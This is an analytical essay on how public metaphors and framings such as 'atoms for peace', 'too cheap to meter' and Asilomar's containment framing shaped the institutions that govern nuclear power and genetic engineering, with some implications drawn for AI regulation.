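# How public metaphors shaped the governance of nuclear power and biotechnology, and what that suggests for AI

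## What a framing is and how it could change a law

Most people first learn about a new technology through a comparison with something familiar, and these public metaphors may affect how governments regulate it. Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are two well-documented cases. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower used the phrase "atoms for peace" at the United Nations to promote civilian nuclear technology. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, *Time* magazine put the words "Nuclear Nightmare" on its cover (Nisbet, 2009, in *Communicating Climate Change*). Supporters of modified crops presented them as ordinary farm products, while opponents called them "Frankenfood". Both technologies ended up with regulators, supporters and organised opponents, in a mix that varied considerably by country. Scholars dispute how much these descriptions influenced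 the outcome, since accidents, rising costs and lobbying could explain much of the same history. The dispute matters in practice now because legislatures are writing early laws on artificial intelligence (AI) while people argue over what to compare it with.

### Framing and metaphor

A framing is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects of it more noticeable than others. In the article *Framing*, Entman (1993) explained that a speaker can use this selection to define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement or recommend a remedy. American reporters during the Cold War often did all four, treating a foreign civil war as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, atheistic aggression as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy.

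A metaphor is a framing that describes one thing as another, but many framings contain no metaphor. In an experiment, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. In one version, the first programme would save 200 people and the second offered a one-in-three chance of saving everyone; 72 percent chose the first. In the other version, 400 people would die under the first programme and the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would. Only 22 percent now chose the first, although the outcomes were identical. This 50-point gap is a framing effect, the difference in opinion between people to whom researchers randomly give different framings of the same issue. Neither version used a metaphor. Calling the disease an invading army would have been one, and might have led readers to bring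 in ideas about enemies and mobilisation that were not in the original question.

Lawyers also speak of analogies, comparisons that help explain or predict something. Matthijs Maas uses "metaphor" and "analogy" more or less interchangeably in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, written for the legal research institute LawAI, on the grounds that people process the two in similar ways.

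The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani, who studied the American debate over nuclear energy, used the term "interpretive package" for a framing together with its stock phrases, images and examples. A metaphor is often the quickest way to evoke a package, since two words on a magazine cover can bring a whole storyline to mind. But the same framing can support opposing policies. Opponents of climate legislation warned for years of economic damage, and Nisbet describes how environmental advocates then used the same economic framing to promise "green jobs".

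A fairly small set of framings recurs across scientific disputes. *A Typology of Frames Specific to Science-Related Issues*, by Nisbet and Scheufele, lists the first seven below. Nisbet says political reporters prefer the last.

| Framing | What the speaker makes the issue about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Social progress | Better lives and solved problems, or harmony with nature | Nuclear electricity "too cheap to meter" |
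| Economic development and competitiveness | Investment, markets, national standing | Critics in the 1970s: reactors are "not cost-effective" |
| Morality and ethics | Right and wrong, and limits that people respect or cross | Christian leaders on a duty of "stewards" towards the climate |
| Scientific and technical uncertainty | What experts know and do not know | Think tanks that question the human causes of warming |
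| Pandora's box, Frankenstein's monster, runaway science | Loss of control, with a call for precaution or a sense of fatalism | "Nuclear Nightmare" |
| Public accountability and governance | Who owns and controls the technology, and in whose interest | The nuclear industry as a "powerful special interest" |
| Third way or alternative path | A compromise, or a different route to the same goal | Solar, hydro and wind power as routes to energy independence |
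| Conflict and strategy | Who is winning, and by what tactics | Campaign-style reporting of climate bills |

Gamson and Modigliani drew the first version of this list from nuclear energy, and later researchers developed it in studies of food and medical biotechnology. As expected, the list fits both technologies well, but it may miss framings specific to AI. It lacked one used for climate change, where advocates began to present warming as a threat to public health.

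### From a description to a rule

For a framing to change a law and leave something behind, six things have to happen:

1. A description spreads through speeches, advertising or the news.
2. Opinion shifts, among the public or among officials.
3. The issue moves to a new venue.
4. Legislators, regulators or judges write a rule.
5. The rule creates a body, or gives new powers to an existing one.
6. The body survives.

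The process can fail at any point. Entman warned that a framing researchers find in a text may have no influence on its readers, who interpret what they read through ideas they already hold. Governance can also change without a new framing, as when a government sets up an agency after an accident.

At the second link, the policy image changes, both in its facts and in its tone. The term comes from the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones and means the prevailing public understanding of a policy. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) uses nuclear power as an example. While Americans associated reactors with economic progress and technical expertise, a few specialists made policy undisturbed. That arrangement began to collapse when opponents raised images of danger and environmental damage. Much of the evidence for such shifts comes from counts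 of friendly and hostile news articles.

A venue is a body with authority over an issue, such as a committee, agency, court or state government. Baumgartner and Jones use the term "policy monopoly" for a small set of bodies that controls an issue and is protected by a favourable policy image. According to Cairney's *Punctuated Equilibrium* (2011), its members keep outsiders away by presenting the problem as solved, dull or too technical for anyone else. Excluded people can respond by "venue shopping", which means taking the issue to a body that may see it differently. In the 1960s, American environmental groups that were unhappy with the decisions of one branch of the federal government appealed to members of Congress who had not been involved. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which gave such groups better access to the courts.

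Image and venue tend to shift together. New participants bring new concerns, which change the image further and attract more participants. The venue can also change without a mass audience. A court or a specialised committee may respond to a narrow technical argument that never reaches the newspapers, so the second link can involve only officials, and an opinion poll would miss it. When opposition becomes large and organised, it may become a backlash, defined here as organised opposition that follows a period of acceptance or inattention and changes law, markets or investment.

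A focusing event is a sudden, visible event, such as a reactor accident, that draws attention to an issue and may lead to new rules. Three Mile Island is the usual example, and it shows why the effects of an accident are hard to separate from the effects of framing. Consumer advocates had been attacking the nuclear industry as unaccountable since the mid-1970s, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a reactor meltdown and a secretive company, had just reached cinemas. According to Nisbet, the accident drew national attention, and journalists interpreted it through existing framings.

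Some descriptions are older and broader than any single dispute. One kind is a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared vision of a desirable future that people expect a technology to bring about, often with state backing. Jasanoff, Kim and Sperling designed the concept for comparing countries. In *Sociotechnical Imaginaries and Science and Technology Policy*, they argue that such visions can steer public spending and the design of technology, and can justify leaving some citizens out of its benefits. Their opening case is the South Korean cloning researcher Hwang Woo-Suk, whose celebrated stem-cell results turned out to be fabricated. In one poll taken after the exposure, nearly 70 percent of South Koreans still wanted to give his team a second chance if it had the "indigenous technology" to produce cloned human embryos. The paper attributes this support to a national hope of economic leadership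 through science. Such an imaginary would act on the chain from the start, since it affects which new descriptions an audience finds plausible.

The last link differs from the others because an institution can outlive the belief that produced it. Baumgartner and colleagues argue that new institutions often set the terms of policy long after an issue has left the news. For example, enthusiasm for nuclear power from the 1940s led officials to support the industry and defer to its experts. The costs took some twenty years to become clear, and by the time public opinion turned, as Cairney puts it, the policy was too far advanced to reverse easily.

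### Maas's five stages

The chain begins once a technology has reached the public. Maas starts earlier and finds metaphors at work at five stages.

The first is innovation. Some scholars argue that engineers kept believing in electric cars in the early 2000s partly because they thought of the car as a "computer on wheels". The second is the academic study of a technology's effects, where an analogy determines which disciplines take an interest. Lawyers, for example, began studying software code because of its likeness to legal text. The third is the regulatory agenda. Campaigners helped to win bans on blinding lasers and landmines by focusing on the injuries these weapons cause, but had less success with the same approach to "killer robots".

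The fourth stage is policymaking, where the way a technology is described makes some policy tools look natural and others irrelevant. Officials who treat AI systems as "products" will turn to product-safety law, which LawAI considers poorly suited to risks that arise during development. The fifth stage is legislation and adjudication. In copyright suits over image generators, the plaintiffs called the software a sophisticated collage tool. Critics replied that it was more like an art inspector taking measurements, which would make the training lawful.

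The difference between product-based and process-based regulation of biotechnology shows most clearly how a description can have legal consequences at the last two stages. Product-based rules apply because of the finished product's properties, while process-based rules apply because of how it was made. Under a purely product-based rule, a herbicide-resistant crop faces the same review whether a breeder crossed two plants or a laboratory inserted a gene. A process-based rule may require a permit only for the crop with the inserted gene. "It is just another crop" is therefore an argument for product-based rules, and "it is something new in nature" is an argument for process-based ones.

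LawAI's review, which also lists 55 analogies for AI, gives stronger evidence that metaphors can matter than of how much they matter. It cites an experiment in which some people read a description of crime as a "beast" and others as a "virus". Those who read the "virus" version gave more weight to social remedies, but most of them still preferred law and order. The five stages also end with the courts and don't cover whether a new body survives.

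### Lasting and safety-relevant institutions

A lasting institution is a body or rule with a legal mandate, staff and money that has survived at least one change of government and a loss of public attention. Each part can be checked. The mandate must come from a statute or order, and budgets and staff numbers are usually on record. The party in power must have changed since the body began work, and news coverage or public concern must have fallen from its peak.

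A safety-relevant institution is a body or rule that can inspect, delay or stop dangerous activity, or produce information that changes what developers do. The information criterion is the easiest to claim but the hardest to meet, because it requires an actual case in which the body's findings led a developer to change course.

An institution can pass one of the two tests, durability and the power to stop work, and fail the other. An office that promotes an industry may keep its budget for fifty years without being able to stop anything, while an emergency moratorium can halt all work but lapse within a year.

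### What else could explain the rules

Accidents and cost could also explain changes that seem to come from framing. Governments may act because something has gone wrong, whatever words people use. If utilities stopped ordering reactors because reactors lost money, nuclear power may have declined even without the language of danger. But public fear can also raise costs by producing stricter rules and longer delays.

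The third rival explanation is that organised interests shape the framing, rather than the other way round. Baumgartner and Jones (1991) argue in *The Politics of Disequilibrium* that industries build institutions that favour them during waves of enthusiasm, with the help of officials who share their interests. They sometimes lose these institutions decades later, as public understanding changes and opponents find new lines of attack. On a strict version of this view, the slogan is only a tool of whoever is winning. Entman came close to this position when he called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power".

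American crime policy shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a policy change. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings, and the share of Americans who named crime as the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues compared all three series but could not single out a primary cause.

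To show that a framing caused a rule, a researcher has to show that the framing came before the decision, and preferably before the accident that prompted it. The rule should also have features that the framing suggests and rival framings do not, because a reactor accident explains why a government acted but not why it chose a licensing board over stricter liability. Records of private deliberation are stronger evidence than speeches, because politicians can choose their words after they have made up their minds. The most persuasive evidence would be two places with similar accidents, costs and lobbies but different framings and different laws.

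No single kind of evidence covers all six links. News archives show when a description spread, but little about whether anyone believed it. Polls and focus groups provide evidence on the second link, but an accident can change opinion and language at the same time, which makes it hard to tell whether the language changed the opinion. Experiments avoid that problem by assigning the wording at random. They are the best test of whether words change opinions, though they usually measure answers given minutes later and involve no legislature. Statutes, hearings and court opinions document the third, fourth and fifth links, and later budgets and amendments document the sixth. Comparing countries is the only way to observe the whole chain while holding an accident roughly constant. Governments everywhere learned of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and did not all respond the same way, but they also differed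 in their energy supplies, courts and party systems.

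## Nuclear power in the United States: the laws and the language used to justify them

### The atom as a military secret

The first American law on nuclear technology treated it as a weapon to keep secret. After the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, Congress had to decide who would control the army's bomb project. Many of the project's scientists campaigned against a bill that gave military officers a large role, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 instead set up a five-member civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was working on the law, and the final version imposed strict controls. The AEC owned all fissionable material, no private firm could own a reactor, and "restricted data" about nuclear technology was secret from the moment anyone produced it. Congress also created a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy to oversee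 the AEC. Together the two bodies ran nuclear policy for almost thirty years, forming what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly.

The United States also proposed international control. In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch told the United Nations that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead". Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mining, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted a ban on the weapons first and refused to give up its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Although neither side disputed that atomic weapons were a grave danger, the plan went no further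 because they could not agree on who would disarm first.

### Atoms for Peace

Despite American secrecy, the United States lost its monopoly on the atomic bomb when the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, Eisenhower first described the destructive power of the American arsenal, then proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity. According to the historian Pope, in *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, the AEC's first chairman, David Lilienthal, wrote in 1963 that a determination to prove the atom had a peaceful use had led to excessive advocacy of nuclear power.

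The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began work in 1957. Its member states tasked it with spreading civilian nuclear technology and checking that countries did not divert it to weapons. The shared stock of uranium stayed small. Inspection became the agency's main power after 1970, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty required countries without nuclear weapons to accept it. IAEA inspectors can visit sites and measure nuclear material, and its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but the agency can't shut down a reactor. It has lasted nearly seventy years, and some people now propose it as a model for governing AI.

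The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own reactors under an AEC licence, but the government still owned the fuel. Congress told the AEC both to encourage this industry and to protect the public from it. Eisenhower's speech came eight months before the Act, so it may have helped the bill pass. But the Joint Committee had already held hearings on private ownership in the summer of 1953. This suggests the speech mainly gave supporters a better argument for a change they already wanted.

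The AEC's double role soon caused trouble. In 1956 its own safety advisers found too little evidence that an experimental reactor planned near Detroit could run safely there. The AEC withheld their report from the public and issued a construction permit. In response, Congress established the advisers in law as the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards in 1957 and required them to review licence applications and publish their findings. Part of the Detroit-area reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without harming the public.

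### "Too cheap to meter"

In September 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the AEC, told a meeting of science writers that their children would enjoy "electrical energy too cheap to meter". He also predicted an end to famine, fast and safe travel, and much longer lives. Critics have quoted the phrase ever since as the nuclear industry's broken promise.

Strauss did not name the source of this electricity, and defenders of the industry later said he meant fusion, which joins atomic nuclei, rather than the fission that powers reactors. An industry association made this case in 1980, citing Strauss's son and former AEC staff. They argued that Strauss championed the AEC's fusion programme but could not mention it because it was still secret.

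For the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Too Cheap to Meter*, government historian Thomas Wellock checked this claim against Strauss's papers and found no sign that Strauss was secretly referring to fusion. Staff suggestions for the speech dealt with the AEC's reactor programme, and the speech discussed the economics of fission. When asked about "commercial power from atomic piles" on the radio a few days later, Strauss repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it. In 1955, when he could discuss fusion, he called it a very long-range prospect. Wellock concludes that Strauss meant fission but was speaking only for himself, since he had told the audience that a government body should not make predictions.

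The electricity industry disliked the phrase "too cheap to meter" from the start. The head of one Cleveland utility called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. A trade magazine worried that companies would find it harder to explain their prices. The phrase can't have led to the 1954 Act, because Eisenhower signed the Act about two weeks before the speech in which the phrase appeared. It was more useful to later critics, who cited it as evidence that nuclear officials could not be trusted.

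### A limit on liability

In 1955 the AEC asked for proposals to build reactors and offered subsidies, but Pope describes the response as tepid. One obstacle was that a serious accident could bankrupt a utility or a reactor manufacturer, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. In March 1957 an AEC study estimated that a worst-case accident at a large reactor could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage.

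Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. It limited total claims from one accident to $560 million, of which the government would pay up to $500 million. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the law was meant to guarantee money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment. While officials were promoting the peaceful atom, companies were asking for protection from the costs of a catastrophe. That request is better evidence of what the companies believed than their advertising. Commercial interests explain this law more directly than any public description of nuclear power does.

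The industry has since taken over the government's share by insuring itself. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that each plant site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceed that, the owner of every large reactor pays up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With 95 reactors covered, the insurance and these payments together come to about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a permitted surcharge. Congress would have to decide who pays for any damages beyond that.

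Critics call Price-Anderson's liability limit a subsidy that spares the industry the full cost of an accident. Supporters answer that victims get paid faster and more reliably than they would through ordinary lawsuits. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led to about $71 million in payments, and no American accident has exhausted the first layer of insurance. But the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the limit for a similar accident in the United States would be $47.8 billion. Price-Anderson has become a lasting institution, and in 2024 Congress extended it to 2065. But it isn't relevant to safety, because it gives nobody the power to inspect or stop a reactor.

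### Why Congress split the AEC

Nuclear construction began to grow quickly in the mid-1960s, when General Electric and Westinghouse started selling complete plants at a fixed price. The companies expected to lose money on these plants but hoped to create a market. According to Pope, utilities ordered 50 reactors in 1966 and 1967.

Opponents were also becoming more organised, and they began to challenge the AEC in court and at hearings. In 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had made a "mockery" of the new National Environmental Policy Act by neglecting the environmental effects of reactors. At AEC hearings that began in 1972, some of the agency's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as designed. Critics argued that an agency could not both promote and regulate an industry.

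The oil embargo of 1973 gave Congress a second reason to act. President Richard Nixon wanted a large agency for energy research, and the AEC's laboratories were the obvious place to start. In the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, Congress abolished the AEC, gave its research and promotional work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Both people who wanted stricter regulation and people who wanted more reactors could support this law, so it is hard to credit its passage to the conflict-of-interest argument alone. That argument does explain why Congress created a separate safety regulator instead of putting everything in one energy department.

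The NRC opened in January 1975 under five commissioners, no more than three of them from the same party. It can license and inspect plants, fine their owners and shut reactors down. Continuity with the AEC was strong at first, since four of the first five commissioners had worked there, as Geiger (2026) points out in *The transformation of the NRC*. Even so, the NRC used its strongest power early. In March 1979, about two weeks before the Three Mile Island accident, it ordered five reactors to shut down after finding errors in calculations of how their pipes would behave in an earthquake.

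### What Three Mile Island changed

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant and let cooling water escape. The operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency water supply, and about half of the core melted. Pope reports that little radiation escaped and that investigators found very little effect on public health, but the accident held the country's attention for days.

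A presidential commission blamed the accident on poor training, confusing control rooms and a belief within the industry and the NRC that plants were already safe enough. It recommended that a single administrator replace the NRC's five commissioners. Congress and the White House rejected that idea (House Oversight Committee, 2012), and a reorganisation in 1980 gave the NRC's chairman more authority instead. The NRC stopped issuing operating licences for about a year and required changes to control rooms, operator training and emergency planning. President Jimmy Carter had replaced the NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, after the accident, but Ronald Reagan reinstated him in 1981, a decision that Geiger links to complaints about slow licensing.

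The utilities set up their own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), in December 1979. Every American company that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to it. Roughly every two years, a team visits each plant, watches the staff at work and compares what it sees with INPO's standards. The team includes experienced people from other utilities, who may take ideas back to their own plants.

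INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with others, and a poor result can raise a company's insurance premiums. INPO also accredits training programmes and circulates reports of equipment failures and near misses. Each company has a reason to care about the weakest plant, because an accident anywhere could turn the public against all reactors, and every owner would have to pay part of the bill under Price-Anderson.

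INPO cannot close a reactor, and this mattered at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its criticism to the utility's board, and the company's two most senior executives soon left. INPO can therefore affect safety, but here its findings changed what the company did only after a public regulator with the power to stop work had stepped in. INPO's overall effect is also hard to measure because its reports are secret. Companies may speak more openly knowing the public won't see them, but outsiders cannot check whether INPO is strict enough.

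### Did fear stop reactor building?

The decline in American reactor construction began before the accident at Three Mile Island, although many people blame the fear that followed the accident. Regulators granted 23 construction permits in 1974 and only two in 1979, according to Pope. Utilities ordered only about a dozen reactors between 1975 and 1978, and then none for about thirty years. They had cancelled several dozen reactors before the accident and eventually cancelled more than 100, including every reactor ordered after 1973.

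Slower growth in electricity demand is an important part of the explanation. Demand had been growing by over 7 percent a year, enough to double every ten years, and utilities ordered reactors on the assumption that this would continue. In the 1970s growth slowed to about 4 percent, which doubles demand in about eighteen years, so many of the planned plants would have had too few customers.

High interest rates made the problem worse, since a reactor earns nothing until it is running. A dollar borrowed for ten years costs $1.63 to repay at 5 percent interest but $3.11 at 12 percent. Reactors were also taking longer to build, because manufacturers kept making them larger and construction often began before engineers had finished the design. A group of public utilities in the Pacific Northwest started five reactors and completed only one, seven years late and at about eight times the originally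 estimated cost. In 1983 the group defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds.

Public fear could still have led to regulations that raised costs and delayed construction, and industry executives said at the time that it had. Pope replies that most studies found the added costs largely justified by safety and security, but even justified costs can make a reactor unaffordable. He also describes a spiral in which opposition led to more regulation and higher costs, and the resulting delays led to more opposition, so the effects of fear and cost can't be neatly separated. The timing counts against public fear as the main cause, because orders collapsed before the accident, and polls suggest that opponents were not yet a majority.

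In a few cases, local opposition clearly stopped a reactor. In 1962 New York City's electricity company applied to build one in Queens. It withdrew the application less than a year later, after politicians and residents organised against the reactor. On Long Island, another company spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant. After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC required emergency plans for the area around each reactor. In 1983 the county decided that residents could not evacuate in time, and it refused to take part in the planning. The state sided with the county, and Shoreham closed without operating commercially. The NRC had intended the planning rule to make reactors safer, but the rule also gave local governments a way to block them.

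California's restriction on new reactors survived in court because of how the state justified it. A 1976 law barred new reactors until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Utilities argued that only the federal government could regulate nuclear safety. The Supreme Court agreed in 1983, but it upheld the law because California had presented the waste problem as an economic risk. The court would have struck down the same ban if the state had justified it on safety grounds.

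In 2005 Congress tried to revive reactor construction with tax credits, loan guarantees and insurance against regulatory delays. Natural gas prices were rising, and companies expected limits on carbon emissions. By late 2008 they had announced plans for up to 30 reactors, but the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) reports that falling gas prices and uncertainty over climate policy put most of them on hold. Only two of the new reactors, both in Georgia, have entered service, after long delays and large cost overruns. Developers abandoned a similar pair in South Carolina in 2017. Thirteen older reactors closed between 2013 and 2022. Seven could not compete in their electricity markets, three needed expensive repairs, and three closed under agreements with state regulators.

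Heffron (2013), in *Nuclear Energy Policy in the United States 1990-2010*, disagrees that poor economics were the main obstacle. He put eleven hypotheses to 59 politicians, regulators, company staff, academics and campaigners, and accepted a hypothesis without further analysis if at least 75 percent agreed with it. The interviewees were divided on whether unattractive economics had been the major cause of the slowdown. After further analysis, Heffron concluded that economics had not been the major cause, and emphasised poor project management and federal inaction instead. However, his interviewees did agree that nuclear power faced too much competition in some states, that operating companies lacked the money to build, and that the NRC was too slow. Competition and lack of finance are economic problems too, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as "economics". The record as a whole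 suggests that cost and weak demand were the main reasons construction stopped, while fear blocked some plants and made others more expensive.

### Clean energy and electricity for AI

Since the late 2010s, supporters have increasingly presented reactors as a source of clean energy. New York and Illinois created "zero emission credits" to keep plants open, and in 2022 Congress added a tax credit of up to 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for existing reactors. By the Congressional Research Service's count, state action prevented the announced closures of 20 reactors. In 2025 President Donald Trump ended many of his predecessor's climate policies, but Congress left most of the nuclear tax credits in place, even though the White House no longer supported their original justification.

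Data centres' demand for electricity is now another argument for nuclear power. The owner of the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island closed it in 2019, but plans to restart it by 2028 to supply Microsoft. The owner has renamed the site the Crane Clean Energy Center. Two of the three closed reactors that owners now want to restart would supply data centres.

These arguments also appear to have changed what Congress expects from the NRC. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, whose full title includes "Clean Energy", Congress told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit the benefits of nuclear energy unnecessarily. It also required a new mission statement. The new statement, quoted in the NRC's *About the ADVANCE Act*, still begins with public health and safety but adds "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology. The Act had support from both parties and also covered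 fees, staffing and licensing procedures. The new description of nuclear power's purpose appeared first in public argument, then in the statute and then in the agency's official mission, although lobbying and rising demand could have produced the same law.

Trump went further in his executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (May 2025). He blamed the NRC for the shortage of new reactors and accused it of protecting Americans from "the most remote risks" instead of "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy. Congress had deliberately kept the task of promotion from the NRC in 1974. The order cited the electricity needs of AI and set a goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity by 2050. It gave the NRC at most 18 months to decide on a new reactor and 18 months to rewrite its rules. It also called for staff cuts and a smaller role for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards.

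Ed Lyman, of the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls this an experiment to test whether overregulation held nuclear power back. The history above gives reason to doubt that it did. Faster licensing would shorten the wait and reduce borrowing costs, but would not by itself solve the construction problems that delayed the Georgia reactors.

### How independent is the NRC now?

In June 2025 Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner and the first sitting commissioner to be dismissed in the NRC's history. More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 staff left that year, including many senior technical experts. The White House now reviews the NRC's draft rules before publication. If the two disagree, the president decides, according to *How the NRC lost its independence* (Camacho, 2026). Three current officials told Camacho anonymously that the NRC made major decisions only with the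 consent of the White House or the Department of Energy.

The legal protection for commissioners has also weakened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president could fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without giving a reason. The ruling covered only that agency, but the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can probably now fire members of dozens of similar commissions in the same way.

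The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, rejects the idea that speed has compromised safety. "Independence does not mean isolation," he said in June (Acharya, 2026, *‘Independence does not mean isolation’*). Stein's *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate* argues that the NRC was never wholly independent and that this is not necessarily a problem. Presidents have always chosen its chairman, but reviewing individual rules and being able to dismiss commissioners at will gives the White House much more control. Three former NRC chairs warn that the changes threaten the agency's safety record (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025, *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator*).

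White House control has not always made the NRC faster. A draft rule for fusion energy was ready in May 2025 but was still under White House review the following February. Other changes have moved quickly. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing its requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with fixed thresholds, and said the public would still have adequate protection. In a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026), two senior Democrats in Congress asked for the scientific basis of that proposal and questioned the combined effect of 27 rule changes.

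In November the NRC also narrowed the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which Congress had strengthened after the AEC hid the committee's advice in 1956. The committee will now focus on novel designs and important safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). Its chairman supports the change. The change could free experts from routine reviews, but it also removes a second opinion on designs the NRC considers familiar.

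The NRC still has the legal power to refuse a licence or close a plant. Its decisions under a rule completed in October 2026 will show how freely it can use that power. The rule lets companies support a commercial application with test results from reactors that the Department of Energy or the military has already approved, though Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that they must still meet all NRC requirements. In 2025 the NRC's then chairman told senators that an Energy Department official had expected it to "rubber-stamp" such designs. Stephen Burns, one of the three former chairs, told Camacho that the real test will be what the NRC does when one of these designs comes up for a licence.

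## Genetic engineering in the United States and Europe: the laws and the language used to justify them

### Scientists ask for a pause

American nuclear law began as an effort to keep a weapon secret, whereas genetic engineering came out of university laboratories, and its researchers were the first to propose rules for it. In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a common gut bacterium. In 1971 a colleague telephoned him in alarm, because the virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably and might cause cancer in people. Berg dropped the experiment a few months later.

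In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would link genes from animal viruses to plasmids, small loops of DNA that can pass between bacteria. The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when 155 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should replace it. In *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 83 participants from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 journalists. Most of the scientists worked with recombinant DNA, planned to, or knew about its hazards.

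The organisers treated the problem as one of keeping new organisms inside the laboratory. In the published summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), they recommended that researchers build containment into every experiment and match its strictness to the estimated risk. The lowest of four levels required little more than lab coats, disinfectant and a ban on eating. The highest required air locks, showers and filtered exhaust air, along with bacteria too delicate to survive outside. They recommended postponing a few experiments, such as copying the genes for toxins. Containment also solved a problem described in *Trust in Science*, that nobody could measure the danger without doing experiments that might be dangerous. A large majority agreed by a show of hands that most research could restart.

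### What Asilomar left out

This definition of the problem suited those present, since biologists could solve it themselves and then resume their research. Berg had preferred it from early on. At a summer school in Sicily in 1971, about eighty people argued until midnight over the ethics of genetic engineering, though Berg would rather have discussed health hazards. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* (Cobb, 2025) quotes this account from a 1978 book. Asilomar included a session on ethical and legal concerns, but its recommendations were about containment.

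Ecology received only partial attention. One session covered the ecology of plasmids and gut bacteria, and the risk levels took account of possible "ecological disruption" after an escape. The organisers also warned that large-scale use in agriculture might later cause serious problems. But they proposed no rules for organisms released on purpose, such as crops, which have to be grown outdoors to be useful.

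The meeting also did not deal with weapons. Cobb points out that Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there. The Biological Weapons Convention, which banned such weapons but created no inspectorate, came into force a month later. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) discuss this coincidence in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

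Ownership was already an issue during the pause, when Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had both signed Berg's letter, and in 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. Later disputes over modified crops were largely about releasing and owning them, which helps explain why *CRISPR Democracy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls Asilomar a poor model for governing gene editing.

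### The NIH committee

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, set up a Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines that turned Asilomar's recommendations into detailed physical and biological containment levels and prohibited the deliberate release of recombinant organisms. The guidelines bound only institutions that received NIH money, and the main penalty was loss of funding, but many companies followed them voluntarily. This is good evidence that a framing can determine what a rule contains, because the containment levels came before the guidelines and reappeared in them, and no accident had prompted either the levels or the guidelines.

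Congress considered more than a dozen bills on recombinant DNA in 1977 and 1978 but passed none. Scientists lobbied against them, and new experiments suggested that the weakened laboratory bacteria were unlikely to spread. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978.

The question of release came up again in 1983, when the committee approved a field trial of bacteria designed to protect crops from frost. The activist Jeremy Rifkin sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the trial because NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. The trial took place in 1987 with a permit from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Opponents had found that courts would take ecological effects into account, and authority over releases moved away from the committee, which had been designed to oversee laboratory work.

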